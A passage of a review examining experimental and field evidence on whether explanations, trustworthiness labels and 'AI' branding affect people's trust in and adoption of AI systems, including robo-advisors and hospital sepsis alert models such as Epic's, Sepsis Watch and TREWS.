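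These results suggest that people find it hard to tell relevant information from irrelevant information, so an explanation can be shallow without seeming so. They don't suggest that people are content with brief explanations, since people liked the longest one most. Charts of features and similar cases would probably rank near the bottom of the seven-level scale in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, but a vendor trying to sell such a model would still benefit from including them.

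Correll and colleagues did not test a version that disclosed how the model used race, so the experiment can't show how much a good explanation would have reduced people's support. Participants also saw only eight predictions and did not have to decide whether anyone should use the model.

### Labels that vouch for a system

A trustworthiness label assures users that somebody has checked a system, without explaining how the system works. If that assurance is what users want, a label could replace an explanation at much lower cost. Certification was enough for some of the clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed.

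Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Every participant rated products without a label and products with each of three traffic-light labels: red for low trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and green for high. Pfeuffer told participants that the labels reflected seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI, but did not say how good a product had to be to earn each colour.

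Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green, and participants said they would pay more for products with a better label, though they didn't have to buy anything. The statistical evidence for these effects was overwhelming, partly because of the design. The products were imaginary, Pfeuffer paired labels with pictures and brands at random, and each person saw all three colours, so participants had almost nothing but the label to base their ratings on.

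Half the products came with an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through.", and the slogans made no difference. People who knew more about AI distinguished more sharply between the label's levels. Both results suggest that participants treated the label as information.

Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. So a green label made a product more attractive than no label, and a red one made it less attractive. If labels are voluntary, vendors whose products would get a red label have good reason not to apply.

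Many proposed labels show only that a system has passed, without levels. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested such labels in three experiments. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that uses a program called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a certification label for trustworthy AI. The third experiment added imaginary programs for university admissions and for recommending music and television series. The second and third experiments also used a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

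| Experiment | Participants | Label | Increase in intention to use (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and direct messages | Simple | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | 2.21 |
| 2 | The same 232 | Detailed | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846, chosen to resemble the UK population | Detailed | 0.64 |

The label raised trust and intention to use in every experiment, but the increase was smallest in the largest and most representative sample. The increase for the general public is therefore probably closer to 0.64 than to 2.46. The paper's subtitle refers to adoption, but de Almeida and colleagues measured only intention to use. Also, in the MyJob scenario, the employer would adopt the program, and the applicant could only accept it or apply elsewhere.

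Participants had a good reason to respond to the label, because they read that it meant the program met established criteria. In the third experiment, they also read that a panel of experts had checked this. Trusting a system more after reading that experts have approved it is quite different from trusting it because of a circular sentence. The detailed label listed requirements that would be the same for every certified program, so it contained nothing more about MyJob in particular, yet people who saw it trusted MyJob more than people who saw the simple label. They may have learned from the list what the certificate covered, or the label may have looked more thorough.

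The third experiment also varied the stakes. Participants agreed that job and university applications mattered more to them than music or television recommendations, but the label's effect was about the same for both. This differs from the photocopier results, where the empty reason helped only with small favours. But the applications were imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by trusting the label.

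Labels can also make people less willing to use unlabelled programs. People who had first rated a labelled program rated their intention to use an unlabelled one at 3.03 on average, compared with 3.32 among people who had not. In a real market, labelled systems could therefore draw some of their additional users away from unlabelled ones, even if the unlabelled ones were just as good.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no evidence that labels increased trust in AI. Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect on systems that people already trust a lot or hardly at all. This could reconcile their result with experiments in which labels helped, since Pfeuffer's participants placed unlabelled products in the middle. But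 the idea is hard to test unless researchers specify in advance which systems people find moderately trustworthy.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work with AI or study it, and showed them labels modelled on the energy ratings of household appliances. The interviewees' trust in a label depended heavily on whether they found the organisation behind it credible. One called the label very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true".

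### The words "AI" and "explainable"

Hoffman and colleagues wrote that users may be willing to adopt a system that has "XAI", and they put the term in quotation marks. This could mean that a shallow explanation is enough for these users, or that the name alone is enough, even if nobody certifies it. Experiments with the word "AI" come closest to testing the second possibility.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions. In one round it was a standard mouse. In another, a pop-up window told them that machine learning would correct jerky movements and speed up long ones. In a third, they rested a hand on a sensor that supposedly measured their heart rate and perspiration so that AI could adjust the cursor. The researchers even staged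 a small setup error to make the AI more believable. The sensor measured nothing and the mouse worked the same way throughout.

Students expected to perform better with the supposed AI, but their speed and accuracy did not measurably change. After using the mouse with it, they also did not rate the mouse as significantly easier to use or less tiring. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, it suggests that a label might help sell a product without improving buyers' opinion of it after they use it. For the antibiotic program, that would mean more hospitals licensing it without more doctors continuing to use it.

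Earlier studies of the label "AI" have had mixed results. According to von Felten and colleagues, Leffrang and Mueller found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. They also describe a study by Langer in which people thought a system was more complex and competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called something like a "computer". In some settings, however, the "AI" label made people trust the system less and consider it less fair. So a label that makes a system sound more capable doesn't reliably make people more willing to rely on it.

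None of these experiments varied only the word "explainable", so the claim that the label itself leads people to adopt a system has only indirect support. The results may not apply to that word, because a certificate carries the authority of its issuer, whereas any vendor can call a program explainable. Many hospital managers may also not know what the term means.

Researchers could test the label's effect directly by giving two groups of doctors the same antibiotic program with the same explanations, and telling only one group that it uses explainable AI. If more doctors in that group adopted the program, the label would have to be the cause. Researchers could also tell a third group that the program uses explainable AI but give them a version with no explanations, to measure how long the label alone keeps doctors interested.

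## Experiments that measure take-up and payment

In most of the label experiments, participants only said what they would do. Other researchers have given people an adviser they could use or ignore, varied its explanation at random, and recorded their choices. In many of these experiments, participants earn a cash bonus for good decisions, which gives them a reason to care whether the advice is good.

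### Advice for a lemonade stand

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) compared several short explanations of the same advice. The 449 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days.

Each morning, players saw the price of lemons (about half a coin per cup) and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time. They then decided how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. Each cup sold for one coin, up to the day's demand, which was 8 to 10 cups on a sunny day, 3 to 7 on a cloudy day and at most 2 in the rain. A coin was worth 2 US cents. Players earned their starting 20 coins by doing three sums, so that they would treat the money as their own.

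From day 3, an adviser recommended how many cups to choose. Players saw the recommendation only after choosing a number themselves, and could then switch to it or keep their own. The adviser worked the same way for everyone, but its wording differed between five groups.

| Group | Players | Source of the advice | Words added to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisor | 84 | "The human advisor" | None |
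| No explanation | 104 | "The algorithm" | None |
| General explanation | 89 | "The algorithm" | "Based on data from lemonade stands over several years" |
| Features | 87 | "The algorithm" | The general explanation, plus "your previous sales, and market demand" |
| Stated accuracy | 85 | "The algorithm" | The general explanation, plus "with 90 percent certainty" |

Ben David and colleagues measured "readiness to adopt" as the share of players who took the advice on a given day. This is acceptance of advice rather than adoption, because every player had the adviser whether they wanted it or not.

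On day 3, 73% of the players who saw the stated accuracy took the advice, compared with about 57% on average in the other groups. Neither the general explanation nor the list of features did better than no explanation. The adviser then gave perfect advice until day 7, when uptake reached 85.5% overall and the wording made little difference.

That day the forecast was sunny and the adviser recommended ten cups, but nobody bought any, so a player who followed the advice lost about five coins. By the next day, uptake had fallen by a relative 41% among players with no explanation (from about 92% of players to 54%), by 21% among those who saw the stated accuracy and by 16% among those who saw the features. The general explanation did not differ significantly from any other wording.

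Psychologists call this reaction algorithm aversion. People avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it does better than they do. This cost players money in the game, because the advice was perfect again from day 8. The stated accuracy may have helped because it gave players reason to expect about one error in ten. The list of features gave them no reason to expect errors, so it is less clear why it helped. Ben David and colleagues did not test an adviser that kept giving bad advice. In that case, the same sentences might have kept players following it.

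### Aversion to algorithms in general

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly, for any failure to follow correct advice, whether or not the person has seen the algorithm make a mistake. It compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

Others use "aversion" to mean a preference for human advice. Ben David and colleagues found no such preference at first, when 56% of players followed the supposed human's advice and 57.7% followed the unexplained algorithm's. By day 7 the algorithm was 16 percentage points ahead. The researchers suspect that Mechanical Turk workers are more comfortable with technology than most people. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which people followed identical advice more readily when it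 came from an algorithm, but also reports that aversion is often stronger among experts. If so, doctors may be less willing to follow an algorithm's advice than the players in this experiment were.

Take-up can also change for reasons unrelated to the adviser. Ben-David and Sade (2019), in *Robo-Advisor Adoption, Willingness to Pay, and Trust*, offered people the same financial advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, a human or a combination of the two. People were significantly more willing to adopt an adviser at the outbreak of the COVID-19 pandemic, when markets were volatile, than they had been before, and they cared less about which kind they got.

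### Letting the adviser decide, and paying for it

From day 11, players of the lemonade game could choose an autopilot, which set the number of cups without showing it to them first. Choosing the autopilot is closer to adopting a system than taking one day's advice is. Total uptake, with or without the autopilot, rose from 66% to 94%, a bigger change than any explanation produced. After Ben David and colleagues controlled for players' age, gender and attitudes, no explanation had a significant effect at this stage. They attribute the rise to people's reluctance to make financial decisions and to the low stakes. As with ONCOCIN's printer, saving people a chore seems to have increased take-up more than explanations did.

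On the last day, players learned that the advice would no longer be free and said how much they would pay to keep it. Players who had no explanation offered 1.005 coins (2 cents) on average, while those who had one of the three explanations offered 1.774 coins (3.5 cents). That is 77% more, but a difference of only 1.5 cents. The explanations did not significantly change how many players still wanted the advice.

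The larger offers don't show that players valued the advice more accurately. Under the game's rules, perfect advice adds about 0.8 coins a day to the profits of a player who already makes the best possible use of the forecast, and more to those of a weaker player, so either average could be a sensible price for a day's advice. Ben David and colleagues also do not report charging players what they offered, so the offers may be closer to stated intentions than to purchases.

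### Do users need only "very general facts"?

Ben David and colleagues conclude that users often need no more than "very general facts" to accept a system, which is close to Hoffman and colleagues' remark about shallow explanations. The results only partly support this conclusion. The most general explanation clearly helped only with payment. It had no significant effect on initial uptake, and its advantage over no explanation after the failure could be due to chance.

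Stating the adviser's accuracy increased initial uptake the most, but accuracy measures how often the adviser is right and doesn't give a reason for the recommendation. A sensible buyer would want to know the accuracy of any adviser, whether or not its recommendations were explained. The effect shows that people respond to evidence of performance, which is different from being satisfied with a shallow explanation of how a system works.

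Several of the effects are also statistically fragile. Ben David and colleagues compared three explanations with the same baseline at several stages of the game, so a few differences were likely to look significant by chance. A common correction for three comparisons lowers the threshold for the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect) from 0.05 to about 0.017. The main effects on uptake have p-values from 0.029 to just under 0.050, so none of them remains significant after this correction. The effects of the general explanation and the stated accuracy on payment remain significant, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.006.

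The experiment also can't show that users don't need fuller explanations, because no player was offered a full account of the adviser's reasoning. Every explanation was a single sentence, and even the list of features didn't include how the adviser used them.

The reasons given for the advice were also invented. The game calculated each day's demand and, except for planned failures, had the adviser recommend that number. It did not use several years of sales data. The 90% figure roughly matched the adviser's record, but players offered more money for advice with a false account of its origin. This supports the idea that shallow explanations can sell a system, and counts against using payment to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

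After the game, players also answered questions adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction questionnaire. Those who rated the explanation above the median had been more likely to take the advice on day 3, but not on day 7 or on the day after the failure. Satisfaction was therefore related to players' first reaction to the adviser but not to whether they kept following its advice, though they gave their ratings only after the game had ended.

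### Fuller explanations

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested a much fuller explanation. Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent from a sharing scheme in a given hour, for a bonus of up to £5 that depended on accuracy. A model could help them. It started from a fixed number and added a separate contribution for each of six factors:

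predicted rentals = baseline + temperature effect + wind effect + humidity effect + time-of-day effect + type-of-day effect + weather effect

About half the participants saw a graph of each contribution. These graphs show the whole model accurately, so a patient reader could reproduce any of its predictions by adding up the contributions.

A group of 180 participants had to decide once, before they began, whether to use the model for all 20 predictions. Those who declined never saw its output. This choice is much closer to adoption than taking a day's advice from an adviser who is always there. The share who chose the model was only slightly higher with the graphs, and the difference could have been due to chance. But with this many people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a useful effect.

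Letting people change each prediction by up to 50 bikes did significantly raise take-up, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found with a different task in 2018. Participants knew that the model was off by 80 bikes on average, and some may have wanted the chance to correct it. If the same holds for the antibiotic program, letting doctors adjust the recommended dose might win over more of them than showing how the program arrived at it.

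*Explanation matters* (Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, 2023) measured attitudes instead of take-up, including the two beliefs in the technology acceptance model, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Participants judged whether the second signature in each of 20 pairs was a forgery. A program gave its answer for each pair and was right about 16 of them. One group also saw an explanation that used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among the players who produced it. Here the players were the pixels in the image. The explanation coloured pixels red if they counted towards forgery and green if they counted towards authenticity, and a slider changed the colouring's sensitivity.

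The explanation had no significant effect on how useful or easy to use people found the program, how willing they were to trust it, or how many signatures they judged correctly. Only the time people took differed significantly, and Hamm and colleagues interpret that difference as time saved.

The paper's title refers to a different result, that people who felt the program had made its reasoning clear also rated it as more useful, easier to use and more trustworthy. But this is a correlation, and people who enjoyed using the program were also more likely to feel that it was clear. Hamm and colleagues measured this feeling with five questions and at first kept four. When the groups with and without the explanation did not differ on the combined score of those four, the researchers then used the single question on which the groups did differ. So the explanation had at best a weak effect on the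 feeling that was supposed to improve people's attitudes.

Hamm and colleagues excluded 27 of the 67 people who had the explanation from their analysis because they used the slider fewer than five times in the whole experiment. They wanted to study people who had really used the explanation, but the two groups may no longer be comparable as a result. The exclusion also removes the people whose behaviour is most relevant to a buyer, since a hospital can't exclude doctors who ignore the explanations. Participants may not have looked closely because nothing depended on their answers and the only reward was a donation to charity.

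### Choosing among good and bad systems

Each of these experiments offered one program that was good enough to be worth following. A real buyer may face several programs, some of them bad. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"), economists call it a "market for lemons."

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built such a market with 330 participants and simulated AI programs. Each participant made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten programs, and they earned 30 coins (about 10 US cents) if the answer was right. Good programs were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. The market contained three, six or nine lemons, and a new set of ten programs appeared after every decision,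 so participants could not stick with one that had worked.

Some participants saw only the programs' names. Others also saw each program's test accuracy, which was high for every good program but also for a third of the lemons. Erlei and colleagues call this partial disclosure. Like the stated accuracy in the lemonade game, test accuracy is information that a vendor could provide cheaply, though it doesn't explain how a program works.

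Suppose six of the ten programs are lemons. Someone who delegates to a program at random will be right 45% of the time, compared with the roughly 55% that Erlei and colleagues expected people to achieve alone. With partial disclosure, a careful participant considers only the six programs with high test accuracy, four of which are good, and is right 65% of the time. Delegating is then better than working alone, so participants should have delegated more often when they had this information.

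Partial disclosure had no significant effect on how often people delegated, whatever the number of lemons, but it helped them choose better programs when they did. With six lemons, they earned about 24 coins more per ten decisions, or 0.8 more right answers, and with three lemons about 36 more. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. As with Explanation Y in the worked example, a count of how often people relied on the programs would not have shown this benefit.

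This experiment is similar to the one Davis and colleagues proposed, in which a good explanation leads people to pick the better of two programs. It suggests that adoption is more informative when people choose between systems than when they accept or reject a single one. But the programs were simulated, and the experiment did not show that an explanation of a program's reasoning would help people as much as its test accuracy did.

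Erlei and colleagues also gave 30 people full information in a market with nine lemons. These participants could identify the one good program every time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. That cost them 147 coins on average, or about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. The wish for control would fit the bike rental experiment, in which people were more willing to use a model they could adjust.

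### A trial with real savings

*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial with people investing their own money on a leading French robo-advisor, an online service that recommends investments automatically. Over 105 days, its clients signed 4,645 contracts for a tax-efficient savings plan.

A new client first answers questions about income, savings, attitude to risk and how long they want to invest. An algorithm turns the answers into a risk score from 2 to 10. At a score of 2, 70% of the portfolio is in funds that protect the client's capital, and at a score of 10, all of it is in shares. The client can accept the recommended score or open a panel that compares it with the others and choose a different one.

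About half the contracts came from clients who also saw a bar chart explaining the score. The bars covered how long clients with that score typically invest, how likely they are to need the money early, how they feel about risk and how much they can afford. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues drew the chart from the algorithm's rules, which the developers could read directly, so it was faithful. But it described a typical client with that score and did not show clients which of their own answers had raised or lowered their score.

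Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of contracts with the chart and 54.63% without it (p = 0.666). The margin of error on this difference is about 3 percentage points, so the chart is unlikely to have raised acceptance by more than about 4 points. The chart also did not change how often people opened the comparison panel or altered their score.

Clients' circumstances were more closely related to whether they accepted the recommendation. The odds of accepting were about 37% higher for people on a phone than for people on a computer, and about 39% higher for first-time users than for returning ones. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues did not randomise these factors, so the differences may reflect the kind of people who use phones or come back to the site. Many clients also seem to have arrived with a portfolio in mind. Nearly three-quarters of those who rejected a recommended score of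 8 chose 10 instead. Someone who has already decided to buy only shares has little reason to reconsider after seeing a chart of typical clients.

However, the trial did not measure whether explanations win customers. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues could analyse only signed contracts, for confidentiality reasons, and they do not report how many people started the process and gave up. The acceptance rate therefore would not show whether the chart persuaded hesitant people to sign or scared them off. There were 2,291 contracts with the chart and 2,354 without it. If the platform assigned equal numbers of people to each version, these totals suggest, but do not establish, that the chart had no large effect on signing.

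### Comparing the game with the trial

The results of the lemonade game and the French trial conflict less than they appear to, even though a few words seemed to change take-up in the game and a faithful chart did not in the trial. Telling players which features the adviser used made no difference on the first day of the game. The French chart gave similar information to people who were also seeing a recommendation for the first time, and it made no difference either. Only the stated accuracy raised take-up at the start of the game, and the chart contained nothing comparable.

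In the game, the list of features began to help only after the adviser had failed. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues recorded clients' choices when they signed, before anyone could have gained or lost money. The trial therefore could not show whether clients who had seen the chart would be less likely to abandon their portfolio after the market fell.

People's own experience of results seems to matter a great deal to whether they adopt an algorithm. In Gaudeul and Giannetti (2021), *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors*, participants traded alone on an artificial stock market for a week, traded with help from algorithms in the second week, and chose in the third whether to keep that help. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) reports that take-up in a three-week experiment of this kind depended mainly on how well people had done alone compared with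 how well the algorithm had done for them. Lemonade sellers got this kind of feedback every evening, but someone saving for retirement may wait decades for it.

Sample size could also explain some of the contrast. On day 3, stating the accuracy did about 15 percentage points better than giving no explanation, but with around 90 players in each group, the margin of error is about 13 points. The true effect could be as small as 2 points, which the French trial would have struggled to detect even with more than 4,000 contracts.

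A better field trial could separate these possibilities. The platform would count everyone who started the process and randomly assign each person to see no explanation, the chart, or a statement of the service's past record. It would then track who kept their plan over several years, including at least one fall in the market. The statement would have to give results that clients can check, such as how portfolios with each score performed in past crashes, because a recommended level of risk is not simply right or wrong in the way a number of cups is.

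If the past record raised sign-ups and the chart did not, the game would have been a fair guide to how real clients behave, and the French result would be due to what the chart left out. If neither affected sign-ups but clients with the chart were more likely to stay after a crash, explanations would matter mainly for continued use. If neither made a difference at any point, people with their own savings at stake and their own views about investing are probably harder to sway than players with a few cents to lose.

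## Evidence from systems in everyday use

"Adoption" can refer to three decisions. A hospital can buy a system or switch it on, its managers can assign staff to use it, and a doctor can choose to use it when nobody requires it. Only the doctor's decision is free in the way the adoption test assumes. Figures on real systems often cover just one of these decisions.

Three systems that warn hospital staff about sepsis make good test cases because researchers have published details of how they work and how hospitals came to use them. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Prompt treatment helps, but staff often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, so managers have a strong reason to want a warning system, with or without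 explanations.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic patient record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

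Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. It raised no alert for 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

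Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's reply that the model would probably have caught 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, but it amounts to one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which is of little use to those who already have. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal one and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

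Hospitals had reasons unrelated to explanations for adopting Epic's sepsis model. Epic already supplied their records software, and the health news outlet STAT found that it had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the model improved care, citing a 22% reduction in sepsis deaths at one health system and 7% at another.

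Hospitals also had an information sheet that overstated how well the model would perform at Michigan. Relying on a stated accuracy, as players of the lemonade game did, makes sense only if the figure holds for the hospital's own patients, and Epic's often did not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

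Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, after each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When the researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For the first version, the figure was 7% to 14%. Even with the second version, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours.

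The first version was a form of logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight and adds up the weighted factors. Such models are among the easiest to explain. The second version combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow, but hospitals that upgraded to it got better predictions.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The University of Michigan's hospital used the first version for its alerts until it switched in late 2024, three years after the university's researchers had published their results. Wong and colleagues mention that the four health systems could not run both versions silently for a fair comparison because they depended on these models for patient care. Hospitals that depend on a model in this way may keep it long after learning that it performs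 poorly.

### Sepsis Watch

The Epic figures count purchasers, but staff may ignore a system after it is installed. A previous warning system at Duke University Hospital sent some patients' clinicians more than 100 pop-up alerts a day, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019, *The Human Body is a Black Box*).

Duke launched a replacement, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates the probability that each patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team watches the results on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about every patient who already meets the criteria or is at high risk. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis.

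The developers did not try to explain the model's scores. In Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, they recall that interpretability was a low priority because sepsis has many causes and its treatment is largely the same for all of them. Clinical leaders preferred better predictions. Staff received a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", similar to a drug label, which listed the model's accuracy and when not to use it. It also included a warning that high scores came without reasons.

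The model behind Sepsis Watch, Duke's sepsis alert system, had an AUC of 0.88 on older patient records and 0.94 on more recent emergency visits. At the threshold for a high-risk alert, however, only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. Because the model flagged about seven high-risk patients a day, a single nurse could check them all. Nurses used the system throughout the six-month pilot, and in June 2019 Duke extended it to two community hospitals.

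Duke won acceptance for Sepsis Watch by other means. Nurses and doctors helped design the system and then recommended it to colleagues. The team showed staff individual cases that the model had caught or missed, and ran it silently for three months before the launch. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time. The team described Sepsis Watch to staff as a tool and never used the term "artificial intelligence" with them, so that label can't explain why they accepted it.

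The nurses' continuous use is weak evidence of what they would have chosen, because watching the tablet was part of their job. The emergency doctors received the calls but never saw the screen. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. The nurses trusted the model because they had seen it identify patients who turned out to have sepsis. The doctors trusted it less and complained of false alarms and missed cases. Some wanted to know why it had flagged a patient. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped develop the system, which may have made the answers more favourable.

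Doctors sometimes asked the nurses to explain a score, which the nurses could not do. Although nobody had planned it, many nurses began reading the patient's record before phoning so that they could describe the symptoms and test results themselves. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation even though a model's output doesn't, and that connecting the two takes considerable work. The doctors at Duke received reasons to consider sepsis, but these came from a nurse and might have had little to do with the model's calculation.

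One doctor had worked out part of that calculation after noticing that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after every order for a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model did use clinicians' orders as inputs, because they improved its predictions. An explanation that listed "blood culture ordered" as the main reason for an alert would have been faithful, but it would have shown doctors that the alert partly repeated their own suspicion, which might have made them less willing to take the calls.

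After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call doctors who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. Researchers have since tested the model at four emergency departments outside Duke. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025), a review that describes this test, also credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment at Duke, but the percentages it gives are from before the launch. The 2020 implementation paper does not report whether patients benefited.

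### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) gave staff shallow explanations of its alerts. A 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States began using it in 2017. Each alert lists the measurements that went into the patient's score, with a star beside the most important ones. The program chooses these by replacing each value in turn, such as heart rate, with the average for all patients and calculating how much the predicted risk changes. The stars don't show how the measurements combine, so they belong near the bottom of the seven-level scale.

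Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians had little time to explore details such as the stars. They also did not think that understanding the reasoning behind an alert would change their decisions, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

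The interviewees came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients and by hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it. They also valued studies of its accuracy. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test it, and whether those patients resembled the physician's own. Staff could ask the developers questions and request changes.

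One of these changes made the alerts easier to check. At the clinicians' request, the hospital's version of TREWS raised an alert only after a patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor could go to the bedside and look for sepsis directly. When asked what would persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned evidence from clinical trials, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

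Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts and flagged 82% of patients with sepsis. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 53% within an hour. Most similar systems have reported response rates of 6% to 45%, or need dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and rejected or postponed the diagnosis in the rest. Measuring only how often they accepted its advice would have made the system look unpopular, even though they responded to most of its alerts.

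The interviews are weaker evidence than the usage figures. Everyone interviewed had used TREWS for months and agreed to talk about it, so the interviews left out people who had given up on it, and some of the system's developers co-wrote the paper. The clinicians who believed explanations would not change their decisions were also only predicting their own behavior, as were the physicians Teach and Shortliffe surveyed in 1980, who believed the opposite. But the earlier group was rating an imaginary program, while the TREWS users could judge a working one by its record, which may have reduced their need for explanations.

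### Comparing the sepsis systems

| System | Recorded use | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | More than 100 organisations in August 2025 | 12% (Michigan) |
| Epic, second version | 95 organisations with 731 hospitals in August 2025 | 13% to 26% (four health systems) |
| Sepsis Watch | Three Duke emergency departments by June 2019 | 20% |
| TREWS | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts at five hospitals | 38% of those evaluated |

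The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers defined sepsis differently and the TREWS figure depends on clinicians' own diagnoses, which the alerts may have influenced. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, gives about 27% for TREWS and still lists false alarms as one of the system's main limitations.

Sepsis Watch came into routine use without any explanation of its scores, so deep explanations aren't necessary for adoption. MYCIN offered deep explanations but required a lot of typing, which Sepsis Watch avoided by taking its data directly from patients' records. The first version of Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals despite performing weakly in several independent tests, so wide adoption by purchasers doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate.

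These cases can't show how much explanations add, because none of the hospitals compared the same system with and without them. TREWS had explanations and a high response rate, but its alerts were also more precise than those of the system it replaced, and its developers attended staff meetings. Duke's Sepsis Watch had a nurse to filter the alerts. If Duke had added explanations, its doctors might have trusted the model more, or they might have noticed how often it reacted to their own orders.

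### Radiologists and unexplained disagreement

Doctors may adopt a system that gives no explanations and still suffer from the lack of them. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital that used AI tools. One department used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, another to help diagnose lung cancer, and the third to estimate the age of a child's bones. The radiologists received results that conflicted with their own readings, with no explanation.

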